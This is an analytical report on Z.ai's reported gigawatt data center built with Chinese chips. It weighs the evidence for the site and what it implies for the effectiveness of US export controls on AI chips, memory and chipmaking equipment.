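# Z.ai's 1-gigawatt data center on Chinese chips and the effectiveness of US export controls

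## What do the US export controls forbid, and how did Z.ai come under them?

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. On 20 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company had completed a 1-gigawatt data center containing only Chinese-made chips and had switched on part of it. Some commentators said the report proved that US export controls no longer stop Chinese labs from scaling up, while others replied that the chips are too weak and too few to support that conclusion.

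The US export controls on China forbid the sale of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and memory, or allow it only under a government license. Many commentators call them sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers them under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so they bind factories in Taiwan and South Korea too. A license requirement often amounts to a ban, because BIS can review applications under a "presumption of denial".

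### Why computing power limits an AI lab

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that this suits it to training and running AI models. Only a few companies can make such chips.

Chips train a model by running text through it, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce that error. Inference means running the finished model for users. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two for each token processed.

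Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 8-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a single H100 would need some 240 years, and 10,000 of them would need about nine days. A lab's stock of chips therefore limits how large a model it can train in a reasonable time, how many experiments it can run beforehand, and how many customers it can serve afterwards. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so computing power is not the only limit, but a lab with less of it has to accept a smaller model, slower training, fewer experiments or fewer customers.

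Analysts compare mixed collections of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated 8-bit speed of one H100, so a chip with half that speed counts as 0.5. The unit is convenient but rather crude, because it doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet it reads its memory faster than an H100 does, and memory speed often matters more than calculating speed for inference. The H200 counts as exactly 1 H100e because it uses the same processor as the H100, although it has considerably more memory.

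That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. ABC News notes that HBM is itself in short supply.

The size of a data center is measured by the electrical power it uses. IT power is the portion used by the computing equipment, including chips, memory and networking, and excludes cooling and other overhead. If a site draws 1 gigawatt from the grid and a fifth of that goes to overhead, its IT power is 800 megawatts.

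### Limits on chips

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required a license to export a chip to China if it met two conditions. The first was that its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800. The second was that it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but had slower connections to other chips, so they didn't need a license.

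In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the connection speed from the test. The test is now based on "total processing performance" (TPP), the rated speed in trillions of operations a second times the bit length. An H100's TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A data-center chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it packs that performance into a small enough area of silicon. The second condition is meant to stop sellers from splitting one strong chip into several weak ones. Sellers must also notify BIS before they ship some weaker data-center chips.

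The chip thresholds remain in force in December 2026. The latest BIS rule builds on the same category of controlled chips, numbered 3A090 in the regulations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A Chinese company cannot easily avoid the thresholds by designing its own chip and ordering it from a foreign factory. BIS presumes that an advanced processor from a designer it has not approved is a restricted data-center chip, and the factory must overcome that presumption before it delivers. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to do this. Chinese designers therefore depend largely on factories inside China.

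### Limits on equipment and memory

The October 2022 rule also requires a license for equipment bound for Chinese plants that make processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or more advanced, or memory chips above set densities. It bars Americans from helping such plants without permission. The Netherlands had already withheld from China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own limits. On 2 December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 more types of equipment.

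On the same day, BIS restricted HBM. It set a limit on how much data a memory stack can move per second for each square millimeter of its area, low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. The rule blocks separate stacks, which a Chinese company could mount on its own processors. Memory already inside a finished AI chip falls under the chip thresholds instead, so Nvidia could keep selling H20s, which contain plenty of HBM.

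The limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) both appear to remain in force. Morrison Foerster lists no change in the November 2026 rule that loosens the equipment controls, and it still lists HBM as a controlled item (3A090.c). These limits matter more than the chip thresholds for a data center without American chips, because they restrict the tools and memory that Chinese manufacturers need to make enough chips to fill it. BIS also warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese line, had probably been made in violation of the controls and that anyone who used them risked a violation too, but Washington has little means of enforcing this inside China.

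### The H20 and the H200

The US government has changed its policy on Nvidia's weaker chips several times. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 thresholds. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The H200's TPP, by contrast, is more than three times the threshold. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, saying it would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. The United States collects the 25% as a tariff. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States, where the tariff is due, before going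 on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, though whether the sales were wise is disputed.

In mid-July 2026, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was the larger obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent begin under its own import licenses. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

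On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but was no longer shipping them and had included none in its forecast. She did not say why shipments had stopped. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

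The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Kessler had seen almost no H200s in Hong Kong in July, and $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, when an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the estimate is too high. In either case, the smaller number of chips that crossed into the mainland is the one that matters for Chinese computing power.

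As of early December, H200 sales have stopped, but Nvidia may still legally apply for licenses to sell the chips, because none of the changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule withdraws the January policy.

### Chips in other countries

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS restricted this with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The same applies to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

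"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt with their servers, so the threshold is low by the standards of AI data centers. Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion:

- Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a license before it turns them over to Chinese ones above the threshold.
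- Building the chips into foreign-made equipment does not exempt them.
- Operators that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. It is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

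The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. Four days after the newer rule took effect, the US government put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

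### What officials wanted the controls to achieve

Whether the controls have failed depends on their purpose, and officials have stated more than one. BIS said the October 2022 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, develop supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors, citing their military uses. In December 2024, it said it aimed to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese semiconductor industry.

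The newest rule has a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a way to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The agency also states a commercial aim, the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes.

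The law firm Morrison Foerster interprets the controls issued since 2022, taken together, more broadly, as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, both civilian and military. The rules are consistent with this interpretation because they apply to every buyer in China, not just military ones.

Congress has its own standards for the export controls. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the United States must win the race to control machine intelligence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If advanced chips are going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, framed the issue as the Chinese military using American AI technology against the United States.

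Of these aims, a large data center full of Chinese chips counts most directly against holding back a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. It counts against slowing Chinese AI only if it delivers enough computing to make a difference. It has almost no bearing on whether American chips reach the Chinese military, which was the senators' main concern. Officials attached no figures to any of these aims, such as a number of chips or a lead in months, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the controls have succeeded.

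### Z.ai and the Entity List

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019 to commercialize the work of their laboratory, the Knowledge Engineering Group. The company's models are named GLM, short for General Language Model, after a design from the same group. Zhipu releases the weights (trained parameters) of many of them, so anyone can download and run them. It adopted the name Z.ai for its international business in July 2025, when it released GLM-4.5. It released GLM-5 in February 2026.

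By then the company had been under a special restriction for a year because it was on the Entity List. The list names organizations that the US government believes, based on "specific and articulable facts", are involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. On 16 January 2025 it added ten Zhipu entities, including the parent company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), they were added because they help China modernize its armed forces by developing and applying advanced AI research.

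The notice cites no contract, military customer or project, so outsiders cannot check the finding. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of the bureau, described the listing as "a clear message that there are consequences" for supporting China's military modernization. The eleventh company in the notice was a developer of lithography technology for advanced Chinese chip factories, so the committee acted on the same day against a user of computing power and a company that might add to China's own supply of it.

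Zhipu said the listing would not have a big impact on its business and that it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. The trade publication MLex, in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), expected the listing to damage business confidence and foreign partnerships, and described the company's closeness to the Chinese government as both an advantage and a liability.

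For computing power, the listing is stricter than the chip thresholds. It requires a license for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including chips too weak to meet those thresholds, with a presumption of denial. From January 2025, Zhipu could not count on buying even the H20, which other Chinese companies could still order freely until April. The later reversals on the H20 and H200 did not lift the presumption against Zhipu. It could still use American hardware it already had, computing rented from others, and Chinese chips. The November 2026 rule now restricts large-scale renting abroad. The listing appears to stand, since Digital Policy Alert's *BIS amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations*, an undated entry in a policy tracker, shows it as in force.

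The Entity List covers goods, software and technology, but does not prevent a company on it from selling shares. On 8 January 2026 Zhipu went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology, raising about HK$4.3 billion (US$560 million).

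## What is known about Z.ai's data center?

Bloomberg's report of 20 July 2026, "Z.AI Completes Giant Data Center With Chinese Chips to Train AI", relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* and the Chinese news site iFeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) summarize the report at length and agree on its main points: the site used only Chinese chips, and Z.ai had finished building it, was running part of it, and would use it to develop its GLM models. The same person said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster is a group of chips wired together so that they can share one job.

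Bloomberg's source did not disclose the chip supplier, the site's location, its cost or how long it took to build. Neither summary identifies an owner, and AI companies often rent data centers or the chips inside them. Tom's Hardware reasonably inferred that the supplier was Huawei, because Z.ai had reportedly trained a recent model on Huawei's chips. But Alibaba and Cambricon also design AI chips in China, and Z.ai may use more than one brand.

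The word "completed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the building has a gigawatt of power supply and cooling, or that it has those and is full of chips. Only part of the site was running, so either is possible. It is also unclear whether the gigawatt is all the power the site can draw or only the power for its computing equipment.

It is also unclear whether the clusters are at the new site. *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026), from the Russian trade publication ServerNews, describes them as clusters that Z.ai already had. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN interpreted the report differently. Its *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) puts at least 10,000 domestic chips at the new site so far and describes the exclusive use of Chinese chips as a plan. If the true number was close to 10,000, the site was nearly empty in July. By comparison, Z.ai's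 rival DeepSeek reportedly plans at least 160,000 Huawei chips for a data center of about the same size, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek计划在乌兰察布建设1GW数据中心，AI成本竞争转向Token生产端* (2026). However, CFi.CN may have confused the site with the clusters, and its figure is only a minimum.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets repeated the story within two days, several with more certainty than Bloomberg's source had expressed. TechNode reported the completion as fact and credited Bloomberg without mentioning that the source was anonymous. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Z.ai "powers up" a 1-gigawatt data center, although the article's first sentence makes clear that only part of the site was running. *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* (Hsiao, 2026) used the same verb but kept the word "reportedly". Darth Sahara (2026), a pseudonymous writer for the Russian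 technology site iXBT, drew a political conclusion on the evening of the Bloomberg report in *Санкции США больше не мешают масштабировать обучение моделей* ("US sanctions no longer hinder the scaling of model training").

The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* notes that the source was anonymous, that Z.ai had not confirmed the details, and that Bloomberg had not named the chips. Yet it ends by describing "a working, gigawatt-scale data centre". Noqta's *China's Z.ai Powers Up 1GW AI Data Center* (2026), published two days after Bloomberg's report, cites The Next Web as its source but drops most of these caveats. It calls the site the "first confirmed case" of a leading lab training on this scale with only domestic chips. It also states as fact that the chips are Huawei's, that they run Huawei's MindSpore software, and that Z.ai trained its GLM-5.2 model there. Nothing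 in the summaries of Bloomberg's report supports these additions. Some may turn out to be true, but Noqta offers no evidence beyond the original anonymous source.

The most misleading change concerns electricity use. Bloomberg wrote that a gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes at any moment. Noqta changed this to a facility "consuming as much electricity as 750,000 homes". A data center's rating is the power it can draw, and it draws that much only when enough chips are installed and working. If a tenth of the site was running in July, it delivered roughly a tenth of the computing that these headlines imply, and the case that export controls have failed would be correspondingly weaker.

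### Did anyone else confirm it?

Several Chinese outlets reported the data center on 21 July without citing Bloomberg. Luo (2026) wrote in the Beijing News article *智谱收购中科加禾，并落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心* that the newspaper had learned of the data center that day, but gave no source. TMTPost's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购* carries a brief STAR Market Daily item that cites people familiar with the matter.

The TMTPost and Luo reports are probably not independent confirmations, because both contain nearly the same passage about how the data center supplies computing while a newly bought software company helps Z.ai get more out of it. TMTPost attributes the passage to the unnamed insiders, and Luo prints it without attribution. Both reporters probably worked from a common text. It may well have come from Z.ai or someone close to it, since it covers the purchase as well as the data center and presents both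 as strengths of the company.

The Chinese wording is also less precise than Bloomberg's. Both Chinese items use the verb *luodi* (落地), literally "to land", which Chinese business reporters use for projects that are firmly agreed as well as for finished ones. Both also call the site "1GW-class" without giving its exact capacity.

In *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, Chang (2026) cited "people familiar with the matter" and later referred to them as interviewees, which suggests that the South China Morning Post had spoken to its own sources. This makes it less likely that Bloomberg's source was wrong about the site's existence, but the article provides no further evidence of how many chips are there. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chang's request for comment, and The Next Web also reported that the company had not replied.

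### The software purchase and the share price

The software company in these reports is XCore Sigma, known in Chinese as Zhongke Jiahe. It grew out of a compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Z.ai completed its purchase of the company on 21 July, according to TMTPost. XCore Sigma makes compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip, as well as runtime systems, which manage programs as they run, and software for inference. It specializes in making such software work on chips from different manufacturers.

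That is useful to a lab without Nvidia chips. Most AI software was written for Nvidia hardware, and engineers have to adapt it to each Chinese design before the chips can run near their rated speed. The purchase therefore makes sense for a company that expects to depend on Chinese chips, perhaps from several suppliers, but it doesn't show how many chips the company has.

Investors reacted strongly. Z.ai's shares rose 37% on 21 July to close at HK$1,219 (US$155), after falling more than 40% over the previous week, Chang reported. Other reports give figures from earlier that day. The shares were up 19% by mid-morning, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱股价一度涨19%，落地1GW级算力数据中心建设*, and over 40% at one point, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AIs stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese chip powered data center*. The Next Web and Noqta reported a rise of almost 20%, which is probably the mid-morning figure.

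The closing price implies that the shares were at about HK$890 the day before and above HK$1,480 a week earlier, so the jump recovered at most a little over half of the loss. The jump is weak evidence about the data center, because buyers on 21 July had only the same reports as everyone else and were also responding to the XCore Sigma purchase and to news about a competitor. That competitor, the Beijing lab Moonshot, had released its Kimi K3 model on 17 July and suspended new subscriptions two days later because it was short of computing power, which gave investors a reason to value any Chinese lab that seemed to have more.

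### What Z.ai disclosed in August

On 31 August 2026, Z.ai reported in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing that it had achieved low-cost inference "across a cluster of over 100,000 domestic chips" (Z.AI Co., Ltd., *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026). It used domestic chips to serve GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model released in August, and described this as its first full deployment of a domestic cluster for very heavy traffic. The company designed the network that connects the chips.

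This is better evidence than anything published in July because the company itself reported the number in an official filing. The results are unaudited, however, and the exchange takes no responsibility for their accuracy. Z.ai also did not identify the chips, their location or their owner. The filing's business review has a section on domestic chips, but it does not mention a gigawatt data center. The site could still exist, but given this omission, it would be surprising if Z.ai owned it outright, because a full gigawatt data center would be by far its largest asset.

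Some or all of the 100,000 chips may be at the new data center, but Z.ai has not said so. The number is compatible with the July account of several clusters "with more than 10,000 chips" each only if some of those clusters were much larger than 10,000, many chips arrived in between, or the August figure includes rented machines elsewhere. Bloomberg's source also described a site for developing models, whereas the filing's figure covers chips that run a finished one.

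On the earnings call that day, the board secretary, Xiao Lei, said that Z.ai gets its computing from its own clusters, rentals and purchased services. It uses the computing for every stage of training and for inference. The source is Eastmoney's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026), a reprint of a report by the business newspaper Yicai. Xiao did not say how much computing came from each, so even the cluster of over 100,000 chips could be partly or mostly rented.

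Xiao also argued against judging a lab by adding up its chips. Z.ai prefers to count "effective compute", meaning installed computing that it can schedule reliably, run for long periods, and turn into useful output. This is a sensible measure, because a chip in a warehouse or a cluster that keeps crashing contributes nothing. It also lets Z.ai avoid publishing its chip totals, and Eastmoney's account of the call gives no figure for effective compute either.

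On the call, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie responded to investors who had questioned why its models have relatively few parameters. He said that blindly adding more brings limited returns when computing power is limited. The company therefore still described itself as short of computing power six weeks after the gigawatt data center's reported completion. That would be odd if the whole site were running, though even the best-equipped labs complain that they need more.

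### Who could have paid for it?

Given its accounts, Z.ai is also unlikely to have bought a gigawatt's worth of chips by July. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was RMB954 million (about US$142 million), five times as much as a year earlier, but it lost RMB2.07 billion. According to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), managers said after the results that annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had risen from US$1 billion in early July to US$1.6 billion in August. This future income could not have paid for a site that was already complete.

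In July, Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion (US$4 billion) by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (Li, 2026). Li wrote that the money would support model training, computing infrastructure and product research. Before that, the company's known stock market funding was the HK$4.3 billion from its January listing.

In September, suppliers were reportedly asking at least 250,000 yuan for each of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. At that price, the 160,000 chips needed for a site like DeepSeek's would cost more than 40 billion yuan, Huxiu calculated. Z.ai's July share sale raised about 27 billion yuan at the exchange rates of the time, well short of that, though Z.ai could have borrowed or bought cheaper chips that were older or weaker.

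Z.ai's past spending also suggests that it uses other companies' machines. Its capital expenditure, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as servers, fell by 83.8% in 2025 to RMB74.7 million because Z.ai had changed how it obtained computing power. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from an automated summary, Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*. At the price quoted for DeepSeek's chips, RMB74.7 million would buy about 300 of them. Li reported that Z.ai's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in the first half of 2026, to RMB702 million, mainly because of fees for computing services, which companies usually pay to use someone else's machines.

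Most likely, another company financed most of the building and equipment, and Z.ai rents them or has promised to. Or Z.ai may have paid for a modest number of chips and plan to add the rest with the money from July. Both explanations are compatible with Bloomberg's report. It is much harder to reconcile the accounts with Z.ai having paid for a full gigawatt of chips by 20 July.

### Where is it?

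As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the data center's location, a photograph of it or an on-the-record confirmation from Z.ai. Nobody appears to have shown that it doesn't exist, either.

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, is a natural guess for the data center's location. It is about 320 kilometers from Z.ai's headquarters in Beijing and has cheap electricity and a cold climate, which reduces the cost of cooling. According to Huxiu, companies signed 12 projects related to AI computing there in August 2026 alone, with a total planned investment of over 130 billion yuan. On 6 August, the Chinese energy company Envision announced that it had commissioned a campus in the city designed to grow to more than 2 gigawatts. The main building could eventually house up to a million AI chips, according to Envision (2026). A lab could rent space at a campus like this instead of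 building its own gigawatt site.

But Envision named no tenant, and other evidence counts slightly against Ulanqab. The city's data bureau listed DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as companies with model-training projects there, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek计划在乌兰察布建设吉瓦级数据中心，凸显能源体制优势* (2026). The list in that article doesn't include Z.ai, though it may be incomplete. Ulanqab is therefore only a plausible candidate, and several other Chinese regions also offer data centers cheap power.

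DeepSeek reportedly intends to add about 1 gigawatt in Ulanqab, partly by building and partly by renting, and hopes to have some of the computing online between late 2027 and early 2028. Wherever its data center is, Z.ai would be well over a year ahead of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, if it really had a full gigawatt of working chips in July 2026. A finished building with some chips in it would be less remarkable.

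### Earlier sites with Chinese chips

Z.ai's data center is not the first to use only Chinese AI chips. In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed one that the telecom company China Unicom was building in Xining, Qinghai province, for $390 million. *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips* (Che and Goh, 2025) reports its chip count, suppliers and computing capacity. On 8 April 2026 Alibaba and China Telecom switched on another in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, with Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Alibaba and China Telecom Turn On 10,000-Chip AI Data Center* calls it the largest publicly confirmed deployment of Chinese AI chips, but by CCTV's count the Xining site already had more than twice as many chips.

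| Site | Company behind it | Chip suppliers | Chips when announced | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xining, September 2025 | China Unicom | Alibaba's T-Head (about 72%), MetaX, Biren, Zhonghao Xinying | Nearly 23,000, rated at 3,579 petaflops | 20,000 petaflops |
| Shaoguan, April 2026 | Alibaba and China Telecom | Alibaba's T-Head | 10,000 | 100,000 chips |
| Z.ai site, July 2026 | Z.ai; owner not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 1 gigawatt |

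The companies behind the two earlier sites announced them when Xining had about 18% of its planned computing capacity in place and Shaoguan had 10% of its planned chips. If Z.ai started with a similar share of its planned 1 gigawatt, roughly 100 to 200 megawatts would have been running in July. This estimate rests on only two cases, and Z.ai may have moved faster.

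## How much computing can a gigawatt of Chinese chips do?

Electrical power is the only published measure of the Z.ai site, and it is a poor guide to computing. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 170 megawatts of IT power, and Alibaba's in Zhangbei, Hebei province, has 169. Yet Horinger holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents and Zhangbei only 32,000, according to *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, two entries in the research organization Epoch AI's database of AI data centers. Horinger has more computing capacity because it runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, while Zhangbei runs on Nvidia's much weaker H20.

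At Horinger's ratio, a full gigawatt of IT power would support about 476,000 H100e. With Huawei's newer chips, it would support about 270,000, and part of the difference comes from how analysts count. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, provides nearly 1.2 million.

### Buildings, grid connections and chips

"One gigawatt" could mean the power that the building can supply to its IT equipment or the capacity of its grid connection. The grid capacity is typically about 1.3 times the IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Neither number depends on how many chips the operator has installed and running.

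At Huawei's Horinger data center, the installed equipment can draw much less power than the buildings can support. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that four finished buildings there can support 286 megawatts of IT power. But equipment fills only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district, which reduces the estimate to about 216 megawatts. Excluding one building that had shown no sign of operating leaves 170 megawatts, or about 60% of what the four buildings could support. This is the most the equipment can draw, and actual consumption varies with the work.

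Gaps of this kind are common in China, where developers can put up buildings faster than they can get chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that they routinely deliver 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months. It puts China's total data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts and describes high vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity for AI. A completed gigawatt building would therefore be large but unsurprising. The analysis also found that Chinese companies had filled AI data centers quickly despite the vacancy and scarce chips, so a half-empty building might not stay half-empty for long.

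### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Chips calculate faster when they use shorter numbers, so any comparison between chips depends on the length used. With 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for inference, Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second) and Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5, according to an Epoch AI report on Huawei's chip plans. That makes the B300 almost seven times as fast. With 8-bit numbers, which most leading labs use for training, it is about five times as fast.

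The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits the first stage of inference, in which the chip processes the user's prompt and calculating speed matters most. The 950DT has faster memory for the second stage, in which the chip generates the answer and repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory.

| Chip | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | H100e per chip | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Approximate price |
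|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | – | 0.76 | 3.2 | $21,000 as part of a 384-chip system |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 8 | $40,000 |

The B300's memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's. At the prices in the table, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, while the B300 does about 3.4 times as many 4-bit calculations per dollar. However, Epoch AI had no authoritative price for the 950DT. Suppliers were reportedly asking 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, and at that price the 950DT is a much worse buy on both measures. Whatever the price, the Entity List effectively bars Z.ai from buying B300s.

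Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and performs 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. That is nearly double the speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* notes that the Huawei system uses much more power. This approach makes sense in a country with plenty of electricity and few advanced chips, but it means a Chinese data center needs more megawatts than an American one to do the same work.

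### How satellite images yield a chip count

Huawei has not published the number of chips at Horinger, so Epoch AI worked it out from the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove the heat are usually visible on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it gets from there to IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

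Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google site in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI then divides the capacity by a factor that accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies.

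It can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin when it mistook the condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

The images also help show whether a building is in use. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapor above one cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around the fans of other towers. These ghosts appear when fans are turning, because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments. At Zhangbei, snow in the fan openings of some chillers suggested that they were not running, since warm air would have melted it.

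The number of chips follows from a second formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the other parts of the servers and the network. It comes from the design of an Nvidia system, but Huawei's systems rely more on optical links, which use extra power. If Huawei's true factor is higher, each megawatt supports fewer Ascends than Epoch AI calculates.

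Cottier and Bye couldn't tell the type of chip from the cooling equipment, so they inferred it from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

### From Horinger to a full gigawatt

At 81,000 H100e for 170 megawatts, a gigawatt would provide about 476,000 H100e. The roughly 112,000 chips draw about 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and network, so a gigawatt could power about 660,000 of them. That is more than four fifths of the number of Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025.

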